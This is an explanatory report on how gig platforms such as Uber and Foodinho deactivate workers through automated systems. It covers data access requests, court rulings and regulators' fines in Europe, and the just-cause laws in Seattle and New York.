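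## What did data access rights and workers' own records reveal?

In Seattle, union lawyers won back a driver's account after learning the date of an alleged incident. Drivers in the EU and Britain can ask a company for such details themselves through a data access request. These requests have produced trip records and, after a court order, data behind some fraud accusations. They have revealed much less about how software reached a decision. In Amsterdam, two drivers still had no proper explanation six months after an appeal court ordered Uber to give one.

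### How a request can expose a mistake

A data request is most useful when the accusation depends on a fact that the worker can check. Suppose a platform deactivates a courier for "fraudulent activity" because one account was used on two phones. At first, the courier can only deny the accusation in general. The courier then requests the account's data and finds a list of logins in which the second phone first appears on 3 March. If the courier broke a phone that day and still has the receipt for a new one, the login pattern has an innocent explanation.

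According to Fountain Court Chambers, a group of London barristers, the Amsterdam District Court's March 2021 rulings required Uber to disclose data about individual ratings and alleged fraud. A driver who has the individual ratings can recalculate the average rather than rely on the company's figure.

The law lets a driver ask for all the personal data a company holds on them, but a driver who doesn't know that fraud scores exist can't notice when one is missing from the file. The drivers who sued Ola asked specifically for its "fraud probability score" and "earning profile", according to WageIndicator.

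A company also has up to three months to answer a complex data request, so it may decide a driver's appeal before the driver receives the data needed to argue it.

### Finding the form and opening the file

In June 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to France's data protection authority on behalf of 21 Uber drivers, and another 151 later joined. The French authority passed the complaint to its Dutch counterpart, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which fined Uber €10 million. Its decision, *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), describes what happened when drivers tried to get their data.

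Drivers first had to find the request form. In the version of the app that the authority examined, a driver opened the menu and then chose "Help", "Account and app issues", "Legal concerns", "Request your personal Uber data" and "Submit a privacy inquiry". Uber argued that an average driver could manage six clicks, and that layered menus suit a small screen. The authority did not object to layered menus in general, but it considered that the number of steps, combined with their unhelpful labels, made the form too hard to reach. Uber ended this violation in February 2022 by adding a Privacy Center to the app.

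Drivers who found the form received CSV files, which store a table as lines of text with commas between the values. Spreadsheet programs often turn these into a table automatically, but that can fail in countries such as France and the Netherlands, where people write decimals with a comma. The driver then sees lines of unsorted values. Uber objected that CSV files are easier to analyse than PDFs and that drivers could look up how to open them. The authority accepted the format but faulted Uber for sending the files without instructions, which Uber said it had since added.

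The notes explaining the values were available only in English. Uber argued that French drivers must pass an exam that includes basic English to get their professional licence. The authority answered that candidates could make up for a poor English score elsewhere in the exam, and that basic English was not enough to understand the notes. The language problem affected nearly all of Uber's drivers in Europe.

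These obstacles are less serious than a refusal, and a union or non-profit that regularly handles such files can overcome them. They are harder for a driver working alone, who may need to find one login or trip among thousands of rows. The fine came three and a half years after the complaint. None of the violations concerned whether Uber had left out the data behind a deactivation, so the decision shows that the files were hard to obtain and read, but not how complete they were.

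### What the appeal court ordered Uber to explain

Even a complete file may not show how software turned the data into an accusation. Legal scholars have long disagreed about whether the GDPR requires a company to explain that. Metikoš describes a narrower reading, under which a company only has to describe how its system works in general, which it could do before making any decision about the person. Under a broader reading, the company has to explain the particular decision, because people can't contest a decision if they don't know the grounds for it.

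Metikoš thinks the Amsterdam Court of Appeal favoured the broader reading in April 2023. The court wanted the information about factors and their aggregate weights to be complete enough for the person to understand the reasons for the decision.

Aggregate weights alone might not achieve that. Suppose a company discloses that cancelled trips make up 50% of its fraud score, detours 30% and unusual logins 20%. A driver would then know which factors count towards the score, but not which one caused the flag. A driver who rarely cancels but once took a detour around a closed road needs to know that the detour was the problem.

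Uber and Ola argued that an explanation could expose trade secrets. According to Metikoš, the court held that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could protect their secrets by disclosing only part of the information. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) describes the ruling more broadly, as if a company could never cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to an explanation. Metikoš's narrower account fits the court's reasoning better, since partial disclosure lets a company keep some details secret.

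### The €584,000 penalty

On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber had not complied with the order for two of the drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal. The most detailed account is *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from ADCU, the union that had backed the drivers. According to the release, Uber had sent them more information about its human review but nothing meaningful about the profiling, the factors or the logic that led to their deactivation. Uber said it needed to protect its security and trade secrets, and again denied that the decisions had been automated. The court rejected these arguments.

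Judge R.A. Dudok van Heel wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid revealing its business and revenue model, but did not find that this was Uber's motive. Concern about cheating could also have been a reason to say little, though it would not have excused Uber from obeying the order.

The penalty was €4,000 a day, so €584,000 covers 146 days and must have started accruing in about mid-May. The judge refused to cap it, reasoning that payments of this size could give Uber enough incentive to comply, but Uber had not complied in the first 146 days. At that rate, failing to comply costs about €1.5 million a year, which a company of Uber's size can easily afford. The sum was large for the drivers, at €292,000 each if they shared it equally. But Uber owed it for failing to explain itself, whether or not the deactivations were wrongful, and paying it did not restore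 anyone's account.

The court considered Uber's explanation to a third driver sufficient, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023). This weakens Uber's argument about secrecy, because the company could evidently explain one fraud decision adequately. The other two cases might have involved more sensitive detection methods, but the appeal court had already allowed for that by accepting a partial explanation.

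It is unclear whether Uber later gave the two drivers the missing information, paid the penalty or appealed. Uber had deactivated them by October 2020, when the union announced their lawsuit. Even if Uber complied the day after the ruling, they would have waited three years to learn how the software had assessed them. By then, a driver might no longer have the dashcam recording, receipt or message needed to answer the accusation.

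### Trade secrets after Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The EU Court of Justice later considered a similar dispute. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give the customer meaningful information about the logic involved. A second court, which had to enforce the ruling, asked the Court of Justice what information the company had to provide to comply.

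According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment in case C-203/22, a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to an automated decision, so that the person affected can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

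A driver, for example, might learn that the software flagged the account after six long detours in a month and would not have flagged it after three. The driver could then explain each of the six trips. Knowing this threshold would be far more useful than knowing that detours make up 30% of a score.

A dishonest driver could also learn from it to stop at three, which is the strongest reason for keeping fraud rules secret. Under the Court's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access whenever a trade secret is at risk. In the example, a judge could let the driver see the six trips but keep the threshold confidential.

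A company in Uber's position could therefore no longer keep the material to itself by citing secrecy. However, a driver may still need a lawsuit or a regulator's help to get the explanation, and both take time. The judgment also concerns automated decisions, so it does not help drivers in the position of driver 3 in Amsterdam, whose claim to an explanation failed because there was evidence of an interview.

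### What Worker Info Exchange documented

Worker Info Exchange, which brought the Amsterdam cases in support of ADCU, has tried to make data requests useful to more than one driver at a time. Its founder, James Farrar, also won a UK Supreme Court case that made Uber recognise its drivers as workers, as Privacy International's *Managed by Bots* explains. Farrar was ADCU's general secretary at the time of the 2023 penalty, so the two organisations' accounts are not independent.

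In December 2021, Worker Info Exchange, Privacy International and ADCU published *Managed by Bots*. The report describes the explanations that companies must give by law as often "incomplete, inconsistent, and unreliable" (quoted in Carey, 2021, *Report calls for transparency on gig economy algorithms*). It also found that companies routinely denied workers their personal data, according to ZDNet's *Ruled by algorithms, gig workers remain powerless against automated decision-making*.

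Worker Info Exchange's casework is better evidence of how data requests go wrong than of how often they do. It referred to "the many worker cases we document", but words such as "many" and "routinely" don't give a failure rate. Calculating one would require the number of requests it sent, the number the companies answered on time, and the number of answers that lacked data the company was known to hold.

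The report's cases include Pa Edrissa Manjang, the courier whose selfies repeatedly failed Uber's face check. According to Gizmodo, Manjang insisted that a person look at the photographs, but his appeal failed. "You feel like you're working for a computer," he told the report's researchers. Photographs of a worker are personal data, so an access request should in principle return them, and anyone could then compare the rejected selfies with the profile picture. That might expose a mistake in one case, but showing how often the software fails for Black couriers would require results from many other people's checks.

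A related foundation, Stichting WIE International, has since used data from many drivers in a claim about pay. Its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, accuses Uber of using unlawful automated decisions to set pay and allocate trips. The claim covers people who have driven for Uber in any of seven European countries since December 2020. The foundation obtained trip data through access requests and asked Oxera, an economics consultancy, for a preliminary estimate of drivers' losses.

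In the Dutch data, 48% of drivers were earning less per hour than before, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British data, the share was 66.7% and the average loss £5,337. These figures come from a claimant, and slightly more than half of the drivers in the Dutch data did not lose income. Hourly pay can also fall because more drivers are competing for the same passengers. Still, the estimate shows that an organisation can combine the results of access requests to reveal a pattern across a workforce, which no single driver's file could do.

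The same method would work less well for deactivations. Trip records include the payment, so an economist can compare pay before and after a change, but they don't show whether a driver whom Uber accused of fraud committed it.

### How FareShare collects a driver's records

Drivers in Washington State can't rely on the GDPR, and their union has mostly used photographs of the earnings screens on a driver's phone. To claim lost pay, the legal team typed 12 weeks of figures from the photographs into a spreadsheet. Staff sometimes couldn't easily tell which year a screen referred to. If a week was missing, the driver had to come back for another appointment.

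Nagaraj Rao and colleagues spent six months with the union designing FareShare to replace this work. They built it on FairFare, an open-source tool that calculates how much of each passenger's fare the platform keeps. A driver signs up, agrees separately to join a university study and to share data with the union, and logs in to Uber or Lyft. The data company Argyle then copies the driver's trip history, which usually takes two to 24 hours. An attorney selects the driver, enters the deactivation date and gets a PDF that estimates lost pay with interest.

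Between 31 December 2024 and 31 March 2025, 122 users connected 178 accounts to the tool. Collecting a driver's earnings history took about 2.5 minutes instead of 25 minutes, and producing the report took about two minutes instead of two to three hours. The researchers say the tool could cut the total time by more than 95%.

The union did not save all of that time, because its representatives kept taking screenshots. The attorneys wanted more than one source of evidence and did not yet trust the tool to copy every account correctly. If the screenshots still took 25 minutes, the total time per case fell from between 145 and 205 minutes to about 30, a reduction of 80% to 86%. Over 100 cases, the faster reports alone would save roughly 200 to 300 hours of legal work.

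Saving staff a few hours may help a negotiation start sooner, though it does not by itself shorten a months-long lockout. One attorney said Lyft "will not respond typically until we provide that information", meaning the driver's earnings data. The union also used records from Uber to open talks with Lyft.

The records were useful for more than calculating lost pay. In one case, the company had left out a trip in Vancouver, Washington, and the union's attorneys confirmed the trip from the latitude and longitude in the driver's data. The pay formula needs only 12 weeks of records, but the attorneys preferred a driver's whole history so they could check the company's statements against it.

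### Consent, failed copies and a warning from Chicago

The tool failed to copy data from 35 of the 178 accounts, or about 20%. Most failures involved Uber accounts and came from errors at Argyle, which neither the researchers nor the union could fix. Some attorneys stopped using the tool for particular cases after repeated failures. One said long-term use would require something like "an IT guy who does this".

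The consent process also caused failures. A university ethics board had approved the wording, but some drivers found it intimidating or unclear, especially if English was not their first language. Representatives often completed the sign-up on the driver's phone to save time. If nobody pressed the separate button to share data with the union, the attorneys could not see the records, and the driver had to log in again.

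The union's organisers wanted sharing to be the default, with a representative explaining the terms. That would prevent missed clicks, and the drivers had already come to the union for help. But a complete trip history shows years of a driver's movements, while a pay claim needs only 12 weeks. A driver could reasonably want to share earnings records with the union but not the rest. Offering a 12-week option alongside the full history would reduce that problem, although attorneys would have less material for checking the company's account.

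Uber's security warnings also made some drivers afraid of being locked out of the app. Linking an account sometimes triggered an email about a login from an unexpected place, and one driver in Seattle received a warning about a login from Chicago. Staff had to reassure the drivers, whose fear was understandable because platforms treat unusual account activity as a possible sign of fraud. Uber has good reason to warn people about strange logins, but these warnings discouraged drivers from collecting evidence against the company.

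### What workers' records can and can't prove

Trip records are most useful for showing where and when someone worked. They can show that a driver was across town at the time of an alleged incident, or had no trips that day. They are less useful for showing what happened inside the car. Location data might confirm that a driver stopped for four minutes, but not whether the driver insulted a passenger during the stop.

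These records also don't always show why something happened. A driver accused over a detour around a closed road would still need a dashcam clip or the city's notice to prove that the road was closed.

Past earnings are good evidence of lost pay, but the calculation assumes that the driver would have kept working at the same rate. A driver who had planned a month abroad, for example, would have earned nothing that month even with an open account. Bank statements and tax records can fill some gaps when a trip history is missing.

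FareShare's data comes from the platform's own records, so it can't include a trip that never reached the driver's account history. Records that workers make themselves don't depend on the platform. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues mention WeClock, an app for collecting data about one's own work, and a phone's location log could serve the same purpose. But the driver has to start recording before the dispute, and most people have little reason to do so until they lose access.

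Workers can sometimes guess at a platform's rule by combining their records. Suppose 200 couriers compare their cancellation rates and find that the platform deactivated everyone above 30% and nobody below 20%. That suggests a limit between the two rates. But couriers who cancel often may also switch between two phones, and the platform might be deactivating them for that instead. The group could check by comparing couriers who do only one of these things, if it includes enough of them, but it still could not see any factor that the company keeps out of the account data.

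The workers' records also can't show how often the platform makes mistakes. The 122 people who signed up for FareShare had gone to a union for help, and their records don't cover drivers who left without complaining. An audit of all deactivations would require the company's files, which regulators can demand but workers can't.

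## What did data protection authorities find inside the systems?

Data protection authorities can demand company files that drivers and their unions can't get. After investigating Uber, the Dutch authority concluded that software had blocked drivers over suspected fraud and low ratings with no person involved. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* that the authority's fine of €824,990,000 is the second largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023. The Dutch authority has not published how many drivers the software blocked, or how many of them had cheated. Italy's authority fined the delivery company Foodinho in 2021 over similar failings, and fined it again in 2024.

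### Which blocks the authority judged automated

The French authority, the CNIL, announced the result on 24 August 2026, three days after its Dutch counterpart. French drivers had made the original complaint, and the two authorities worked together on the evidence and the draft decision. The CNIL's notice separates temporary from permanent deactivations, and Uber's defence depends on that difference. The table lists the findings alongside Uber's replies to Reuters, as Sterling reported them.

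| Deactivation | Dutch authority's finding | Uber's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary, for suspected fraud | No human involvement | Usually brief |
| Temporary, for low ratings | No human involvement | None reported |
| Permanent, for low ratings | Sometimes made by software alone | Never automated |
| Permanent, for suspected fraud | No violation announced | Always followed human review |

The four drivers in the Amsterdam lawsuit had permanently lost their accounts over alleged fraud, the case in the last row of the table. The fine concerns the earlier block, which came before any review, so it doesn't settle whether Uber's reviewers in Kraków did their job properly. An automated decision to block a driver on the first day could have been unlawful even if the driver got a careful hearing on the fifth.

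Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said in the statement that Rijo quotes, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." On that view, a platform can't make an instant block lawful just by having someone check it later.

Checking first would cost money, but probably not a prohibitive amount. If the fraud software raised 200 flags a day and reviewing each took ten minutes, the work would take about 33 hours a day, or five people on seven-hour shifts. Some drivers who were padding their fares would continue for a few more hours, but the company could refund their passengers. The announced findings don't cover blocking an account on suspicion that a stranger is using it. A platform might argue that an instant block in that case falls under the GDPR's exception for decisions necessary to a contract.

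### Who removed the lowest-rated drivers?

Uber and the authority disagree about whether a person assessed the deactivations. *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the authority as saying, "There was no human assessment here." Uber denies this for permanent deactivations, but Gore-Langton reports the company as saying that it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which would mean that it once did. This may not be an admission, because Gore-Langton was paraphrasing and the words "no longer" may not be Uber's.

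Uber says that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Its own records should show whether an employee decided each case. If one did, the system should have recorded who it was, when they acted and which files they opened. One investigator spending an hour on each driver could check all 126 in a little over three weeks.

Whether a person made the decision might still be arguable. A company might describe it as human involvement if an employee opened each file for four seconds, or if employees chose the minimum rating and the number of warnings and software then applied the rule. But in either case, nobody would have considered whether a particular driver deserved to lose the account.

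According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, neither Uber nor the data protection authority had published the full decision when the fine became public, so outsiders couldn't check what evidence the authority had relied on. The Next Web expects Uber's appeal to test the disagreement between the two.

### How many drivers did the software block?

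Uber argues that the fine is out of proportion because only 126 drivers lost their accounts over ratings that year. That was roughly one in 950 of its European drivers, based on the total of about 120,000 given in *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*, an announcement of the Dutch authority's earlier fine.

But 126 is the count for one ground in one year, and the authority's findings cover 2018 to 2022. (Gore-Langton and The Next Web say 2020 to 2022, but the European Data Protection Board and Reuters both give the longer period.) The count also excludes temporary blocks for suspected fraud, which the French drivers had complained about. There could easily be more of those, since fraud software checks every driver's trips while only a few drivers have ratings near the minimum.

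Uber's description of the fraud blocks as "usually brief" is also little help in judging the harm. If 1,000 drivers were blocked, and 900 returned after one day and 100 after 30 days, the typical block would be brief. But the drivers would lose 3,900 days in total, 3,000 of them among the 100 who waited longest. Judging the harm would require the full distribution of durations, which Uber has but has not published.

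The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and the authority did not base this one on the number of drivers affected. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so by Rijo's calculation the maximum was about €1.78 billion, and the fine comes to 1.85% of turnover, or about a week's revenue. Uber is right that this is a large fine if the only drivers harmed were a few hundred with poor ratings. It looks less extreme if the software also blocked thousands over suspected fraud, but outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth without a total.

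Part of the fine is for a second violation, not telling drivers enough about Uber's automated decisions. The authority has not said how much of the penalty this accounts for. Drivers who don't know that software blocked them have no reason to ask for a person to review their case. In a survey the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents of the Netherlands didn't know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them.

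### What an inspection can see that an appeal can't

A reviewer who upholds a driver's appeal learns only that one flag was mistaken, and may not find out why. Article 58 of the GDPR gives a data protection authority much wider access. The authority can demand any information it needs from a company, obtain all the relevant personal data, and enter the premises to examine the equipment. It can therefore read the rule behind a flag, the log of each time the rule took effect, and the records of every account affected, including those of drivers who never complained.

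An inspector with a log of 10,000 fraud blocks could first check how soon each block followed its flag. If 9,800 took effect within a second, no person decided them, even if company policy requires human review. The inspector could then check how many accounts were later restored. If reviewers restored 3,000 because they found no fraud, at least 30% of the flags were mistaken by the company's own judgement.

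The last step is to look for a common cause. Perhaps 600 of the 3,000 mistaken flags came from drivers who avoided the same closed bridge, which the mapping software still showed as open. If each driver had appealed separately, reviewers might have decided all 600 cases without anyone correcting the map. Correcting it would also protect later drivers, which a successful appeal usually doesn't do.

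The Dutch authority's earlier case about drivers' access to their data is a modest example of an investigation finding a problem that affected more people than those who complained. French drivers made the complaint, but the investigators established that Uber's English-only notes were a problem for nearly all of its drivers in Europe.

Uber was also able to get an error in the investigators' report corrected before the decision became final. The report treated the hard-to-find request form as a continuing violation up to 30 June 2022. Uber objected that the investigators had ignored newer ways of reaching the form. The Dutch Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens agreed and moved the end of the violation back to February 2022. Deactivated drivers rarely get to read and answer the findings against them before a decision is final.

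An authority with the power to examine every account may not measure how often the software was wrong, because Article 22 prohibits certain automated decisions whether or not they are accurate. The authority can prove a violation from the times in the log without opening any trip records. A prohibited decision against a driver who padded 40 fares therefore counts the same as one against a driver who avoided a closed bridge, although only the second driver was innocent. The announcements about Uber give no error rate, and the authority did not need one to impose the fine.

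### Foodinho's two fines

The Italian authority, the Garante, looked more directly at whether an algorithm's results were accurate and fair. It examined Foodinho, which runs deliveries in Italy for the Spanish company Glovo. Foodinho gave each courier an "excellence" score, and couriers with higher scores could book working hours first. Couriers with low scores might find the good hours, or all of them, already taken. Their accounts stayed open, but the effect could resemble a partial deactivation.

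The Garante inspected Foodinho in 2019, when the company had about 19,000 couriers in Italy, and fined it €2.6 million in an order of 10 June 2021. It found that Foodinho had not properly explained the system to couriers and had no adequate safeguards to ensure that the scores were accurate and fair. The company also had no procedure for couriers to request human intervention, give their side or contest a decision. The Garante gave Foodinho 60 days to begin correcting the violations and another 90 days to finish changing its algorithms.

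The second case began with the death of Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old courier who had a road accident during a delivery in Florence in October 2022. After he died, Foodinho sent him an automated message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms and conditions. The message became notorious for its cruelty, but it also exposed a weakness in the process, since anyone who had checked why he had stopped working would have known not to send it.

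After an investigation, the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million in November 2024 for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers. The regulator again found that the company used automated systems to score couriers and assign orders without giving them the required means to obtain human intervention and contest the results. It ordered Foodinho to rewrite the messages it sent when blocking or deactivating an account, and banned it from further processing couriers' biometric data, which it had used to check their faces.

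After the first fine, Foodinho evidently still lacked one of the most basic safeguards, a way to reach a person who could change the decision. Its systems may have improved in other respects between the two inspections, and the second investigation also covered practices that the first had not, such as face checks. But if the company had set up a working procedure by the end of 2021, the regulator should not have had to repeat the criticism three years later.

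The fine per courier had hardly risen either, from about €137 the first time to about €143 the second. The Garante did not calculate its fines that way, but the comparison suggests that the repeat offence added little to the penalty once the company's growth is taken into account. By the same crude measure, the Dutch fine comes to nearly €6,900 for each of Uber's 120,000 European drivers.

A follow-up inspection six months after the first order could have caught the missing procedure much sooner. An inspector would have needed only to ask for ten recent complaints from couriers and check whether a person had answered them, what that person could change, and whether anything changed. Instead, a new investigation started only after newspapers reported that a courier who had died had been deactivated.

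### Six years for one complaint

The Dutch fine took even longer. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme filed the French drivers' complaint on 12 June 2020, and the Dutch authority dated its decision 17 August 2026. The authority dealt with the subjects of the complaint in three decisions. It fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 over access to data and €290 million in July 2024 over sending drivers' data to the United States. The 2026 decision, the last of the three, dealt with the blocks that had stopped people from working.

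Some of the delay comes from steps that make the result fairer. The law firm Taylor Wessing writes that the Dutch investigation into the data transfers began in April 2021, after the CNIL forwarded the complaint. In the case about access to data, the investigators finished their report in June 2022. Uber replied in writing that September and at a hearing in January 2023. The authority then had to show its draft to its counterparts in other countries, and it reached a decision eleven months after the hearing. These steps account for the three and a half years the first case took, but the third took nearly three years more.

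The investigation may have led Uber to change its process before the investigation ended. The authority found that the unlawful blocking had stopped by 2022, when it had already been investigating Uber for some time. But Uber was also defending the Amsterdam lawsuits in those years, and could have acted because of them or for reasons of its own. If the investigation did prompt the change, drivers who joined after 2022 benefited from it four years before the fine.

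Exactly what Uber changed is less clear. Paganini reports that the company described the fine as a judgement on old policies and pointed to its human reviews, safeguards and appeals process. Uber has met Verdier's objection if a person now examines the flag before the driver loses access. If software still blocks the driver and a person only reviews the case sooner, the harm may end earlier, but the decision is still automated. The authority's conclusion that the violations have stopped suggests that a person now reviews the flag first, but the authority has not described the new process.

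Inspections on this scale are also rare. Rijo cites European Data Protection Board statistics in which the Netherlands imposed fines in 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023. The drivers in this case had unusual support from the Ligue, which brought 171 of them together, and from PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that had helped them request data about the decisions affecting their work. Those requests and the outside representation helped bring about the inspection, so the regulator can't easily be given sole credit for it.

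The fine may not survive Uber's appeal, and the company is also contesting the 2023 and 2024 fines. An analysis from May 2026, which Rijo also cites, found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled by courts or were being challenged by companies. A challenge doesn't mean the authority was wrong, and large companies have every reason to bring one. But a court in Rome has annulled a €15 million fine against OpenAI because the regulator lacked jurisdiction, and a court in Luxembourg has sent a €746 million fine against Amazon back to the regulator.

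### What the blocked drivers received

The announcements of the Uber fine mention no driver who got an account back or received lost pay. The CNIL informed the people who had complained, as the law requires. The fine goes to the state. Under the GDPR, an authority can order a company to change its practices, but its powers under Article 58 don't include awarding compensation, so the people affected have to go to court for that.

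Suing alone would make no sense for most of the drivers. A driver who normally earned €120 a day and was locked out for four days in 2019 lost €480, which would pay for a few hours of a lawyer's time at most. If 10,000 drivers had similar losses, the total would be €4.8 million, enough to justify a joint case. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, the founder of PersonalData.io, told Reuters that the group was preparing a class action to seek compensation for drivers.

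Stichting WIE International's pay claim won't help deactivated drivers much, because the foundation does not seek compensation for deactivations in its summons. The claim also excludes anyone who has not driven since December 2020, such as a driver the software locked out in 2019 who never went back.

To succeed in a deactivation claim, each driver would have to prove a violation and show how much money the block had cost them. Few people could remember which days in 2019 an app had blocked them from working. Uber's logs should contain the start and end of every block, and the trip records would show the driver's usual earnings. With both, a court or a settlement administrator could calculate thousands of payments much as the Seattle union calculates one. Drivers will need a court order or Uber's cooperation to get the logs, unless the authority's investigators collected them and the law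 allows the authority to share them.

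## Do notice and just-cause rules prevent wrongful deactivations, and at what cost to safety?

There is no public evidence yet that notice and just-cause rules prevent wrongful deactivations. Seattle and New York have passed laws that restrict what a platform can do before it closes an account. These laws could prevent workers from losing income, whereas an appeal or a fine comes after the income is lost. Seattle's law for delivery workers has been in force since January 2025, but the city has published almost no results. New York's law for ride-hailing drivers never took effect, because a federal judge blocked it a week before it was due to start. Uber and Lyft say the New York law would keep dangerous drivers on the road, but both laws let companies immediately block a worker accused of assault, when waiting could be dangerous. Waiting is much less risky when the problem is a clerical error,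 such as a missing initial on a licence.

### What a company in Seattle must do first

Seattle's ordinance covers couriers and grocery shoppers who work through apps. It excludes ride-hailing drivers, who could previously use the city's driver centre and now have the state process. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reproduces the ordinance's main conditions in an appendix to its ruling in *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026).

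The company needs a written policy that is specific enough for workers to know how to avoid breaking it and "reasonably related" to the company's "safe and efficient operations". Before closing an account, the company must investigate fairly and show that the violation probably happened. It must also apply its rules consistently and choose a penalty that fits the offence and the worker's record.

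The reasonable-policy test addresses a problem that human review can't fix. Suppose a platform removes every courier who rejects more than half of the orders it offers. A reviewer could confirm that a courier had rejected 60% and correctly approve the deactivation under that rule. In Seattle the rule itself would be unlawful, because the ordinance bars deactivating workers for rejecting offers. It also bars deactivating them for the hours they choose, for cancelling an order with good cause, or for complaining about pay.

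Companies may not deactivate a worker "solely" because of a number calculated from customer ratings. The city considered ratings highly likely to reflect bias against workers of some races and ethnicities. The court added that a delivery customer, unlike a car passenger, has no obvious way to judge how safely the courier travelled. But a company can still use ratings alongside other evidence, such as customers' comments. If an employee finds three complaints about cold food in ten comments, the company might argue that it didn't rely solely on the number, even if slow restaurants caused all three.

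The ordinance normally requires companies to give workers 14 days' notice of a deactivation. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*, the company must also give the worker access to the records that support its decision. The worker has 90 days to challenge the decision through the company's procedure, and can sue once the company has replied or 14 days have passed.

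A company can deactivate a worker without waiting if another law requires it or if the worker has committed "egregious misconduct". That term covers endangering someone's safety, deliberately causing financial harm, and threats or harassment. It also covers failing to keep a valid driving licence, so a courier with a mislabelled document could still lose access immediately. A company that closes an account over alleged egregious misconduct still has to investigate, normally within 14 days. By contrast, Washington State's process for ride-hailing drivers gives no independent hearing to a driver accused of wilful fraud.

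### What Seattle has published

Companies covered by the ordinance had to send the city aggregated data by 31 July 2025 and every quarter after that. Each should have filed about six reports by now, but the city does not appear to have published any of them.

The only available results come from a March 2026 press release by the Seattle Office of Labor Standards, *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge by Uber*. In the first 14 months, 249 workers asked the office about the law. Staff helped more than 30 of them get their accounts back, and more than 20 times required a company to redo the deactivation process correctly.

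These numbers are small compared with the almost 3,000 drivers who used the city's driver centre in its first six months. Companies may now make fewer mistakes, or few couriers may know about the law. The office's limited powers may also discourage people. Until June 2027 it can check whether a company gave notice, provided records and followed the required steps, but not whether it had a permissible reason. A company could therefore repeat the process correctly and reach the same wrong decision. A courier who wants someone outside the company to examine the reason has to sue, which makes little sense over a few weeks' pay.

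Complaint data can't show how many wrongful deactivations the law prevented, because a courier who never lost an account has nothing to report. The quarterly reports began after the law took effect, so they have no earlier figures for comparison. The city could ask companies for their 2024 records, and for records from nearby suburbs where the ordinance doesn't apply. Suppose deactivations fell from 50 to 40 per 1,000 couriers in Seattle and from 50 to 47 in the suburbs. The law would then probably have prevented about seven deactivations per 1,000 couriers. Someone would still have to examine a sample of files to find out whether those seven would have been wrongful.

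### The Ninth Circuit's split ruling

Uber and Instacart, a grocery delivery company, sued to stop Seattle from enforcing the ordinance. They argued that making them write a deactivation policy, and limiting what it could contain, violated their freedom of speech, and that the words "reasonably related" were too vague to follow. They didn't challenge the ban on unwarranted deactivations itself.

On 4 March 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld a lower court's refusal to block the ordinance. All three judges agreed that the ordinance was clear enough, but they split two to one on the free-speech claim. The majority compared it to a ban on racial discrimination in hiring, which regulates hiring even though it forces an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. Even if the policy counted as speech, the majority said, it was commercial speech, which the government has more freedom to regulate.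 Companies could also publish their disagreement next to the policy.

Judge Mark Bennett disagreed, arguing that a company expresses an opinion, often a controversial one, when it decides which rules are related to safety and efficiency. He also pointed out that until June 2027 the city can fine a company over its written policy but not over an unwarranted deactivation, which makes it hard to treat the policy requirement as a side effect of regulating deactivations. The majority replied that workers can already sue over any violation. Bennett would have sent the case back to the lower court for a fuller analysis, and he did not conclude that the ordinance was unconstitutional.

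The companies then asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider. Seattle opposed the request in June (Morse, 2026, *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling*). No decision appears to be public.

### What New York's Local Law 52 would require

New York City's law would stop large ride-hailing companies, in practice Uber and Lyft, from deactivating a driver without just cause, a genuine economic reason or a legal obligation. The city council voted 46 to 5 in January 2026 to override then-mayor Eric Adams's veto.

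The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed the most detailed rules in July. Under its *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2026), a driver would normally get 14 days' notice, including the place, date and time of any incident and the substance of any complaint. The Seattle driver who never worked on the day of the alleged incident could have used such a notice to clear up the mistake before losing any income.

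Unlike Seattle, New York would leave the standards of conduct to each company. The proposed rules cover what a company tells the driver when it applies those standards, whether it lets the driver respond, and what records it keeps. If a company had a good reason to deactivate a driver but sent a defective notice, the driver would not get the account back, but the city could seek $500 for the driver.

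Companies could still block drivers for short periods without giving the notice the law requires for a deactivation, because loss of access counts as a deactivation only after 72 continuous hours or a total of 168 hours within a year. A company could, for example, block a driver for two days on three occasions in a year, 144 hours in all. But it would have to log every change to the driver's access, with the time and the reason. The city could demand those logs, which would give it data on temporary blocks that no US city seems to have now.

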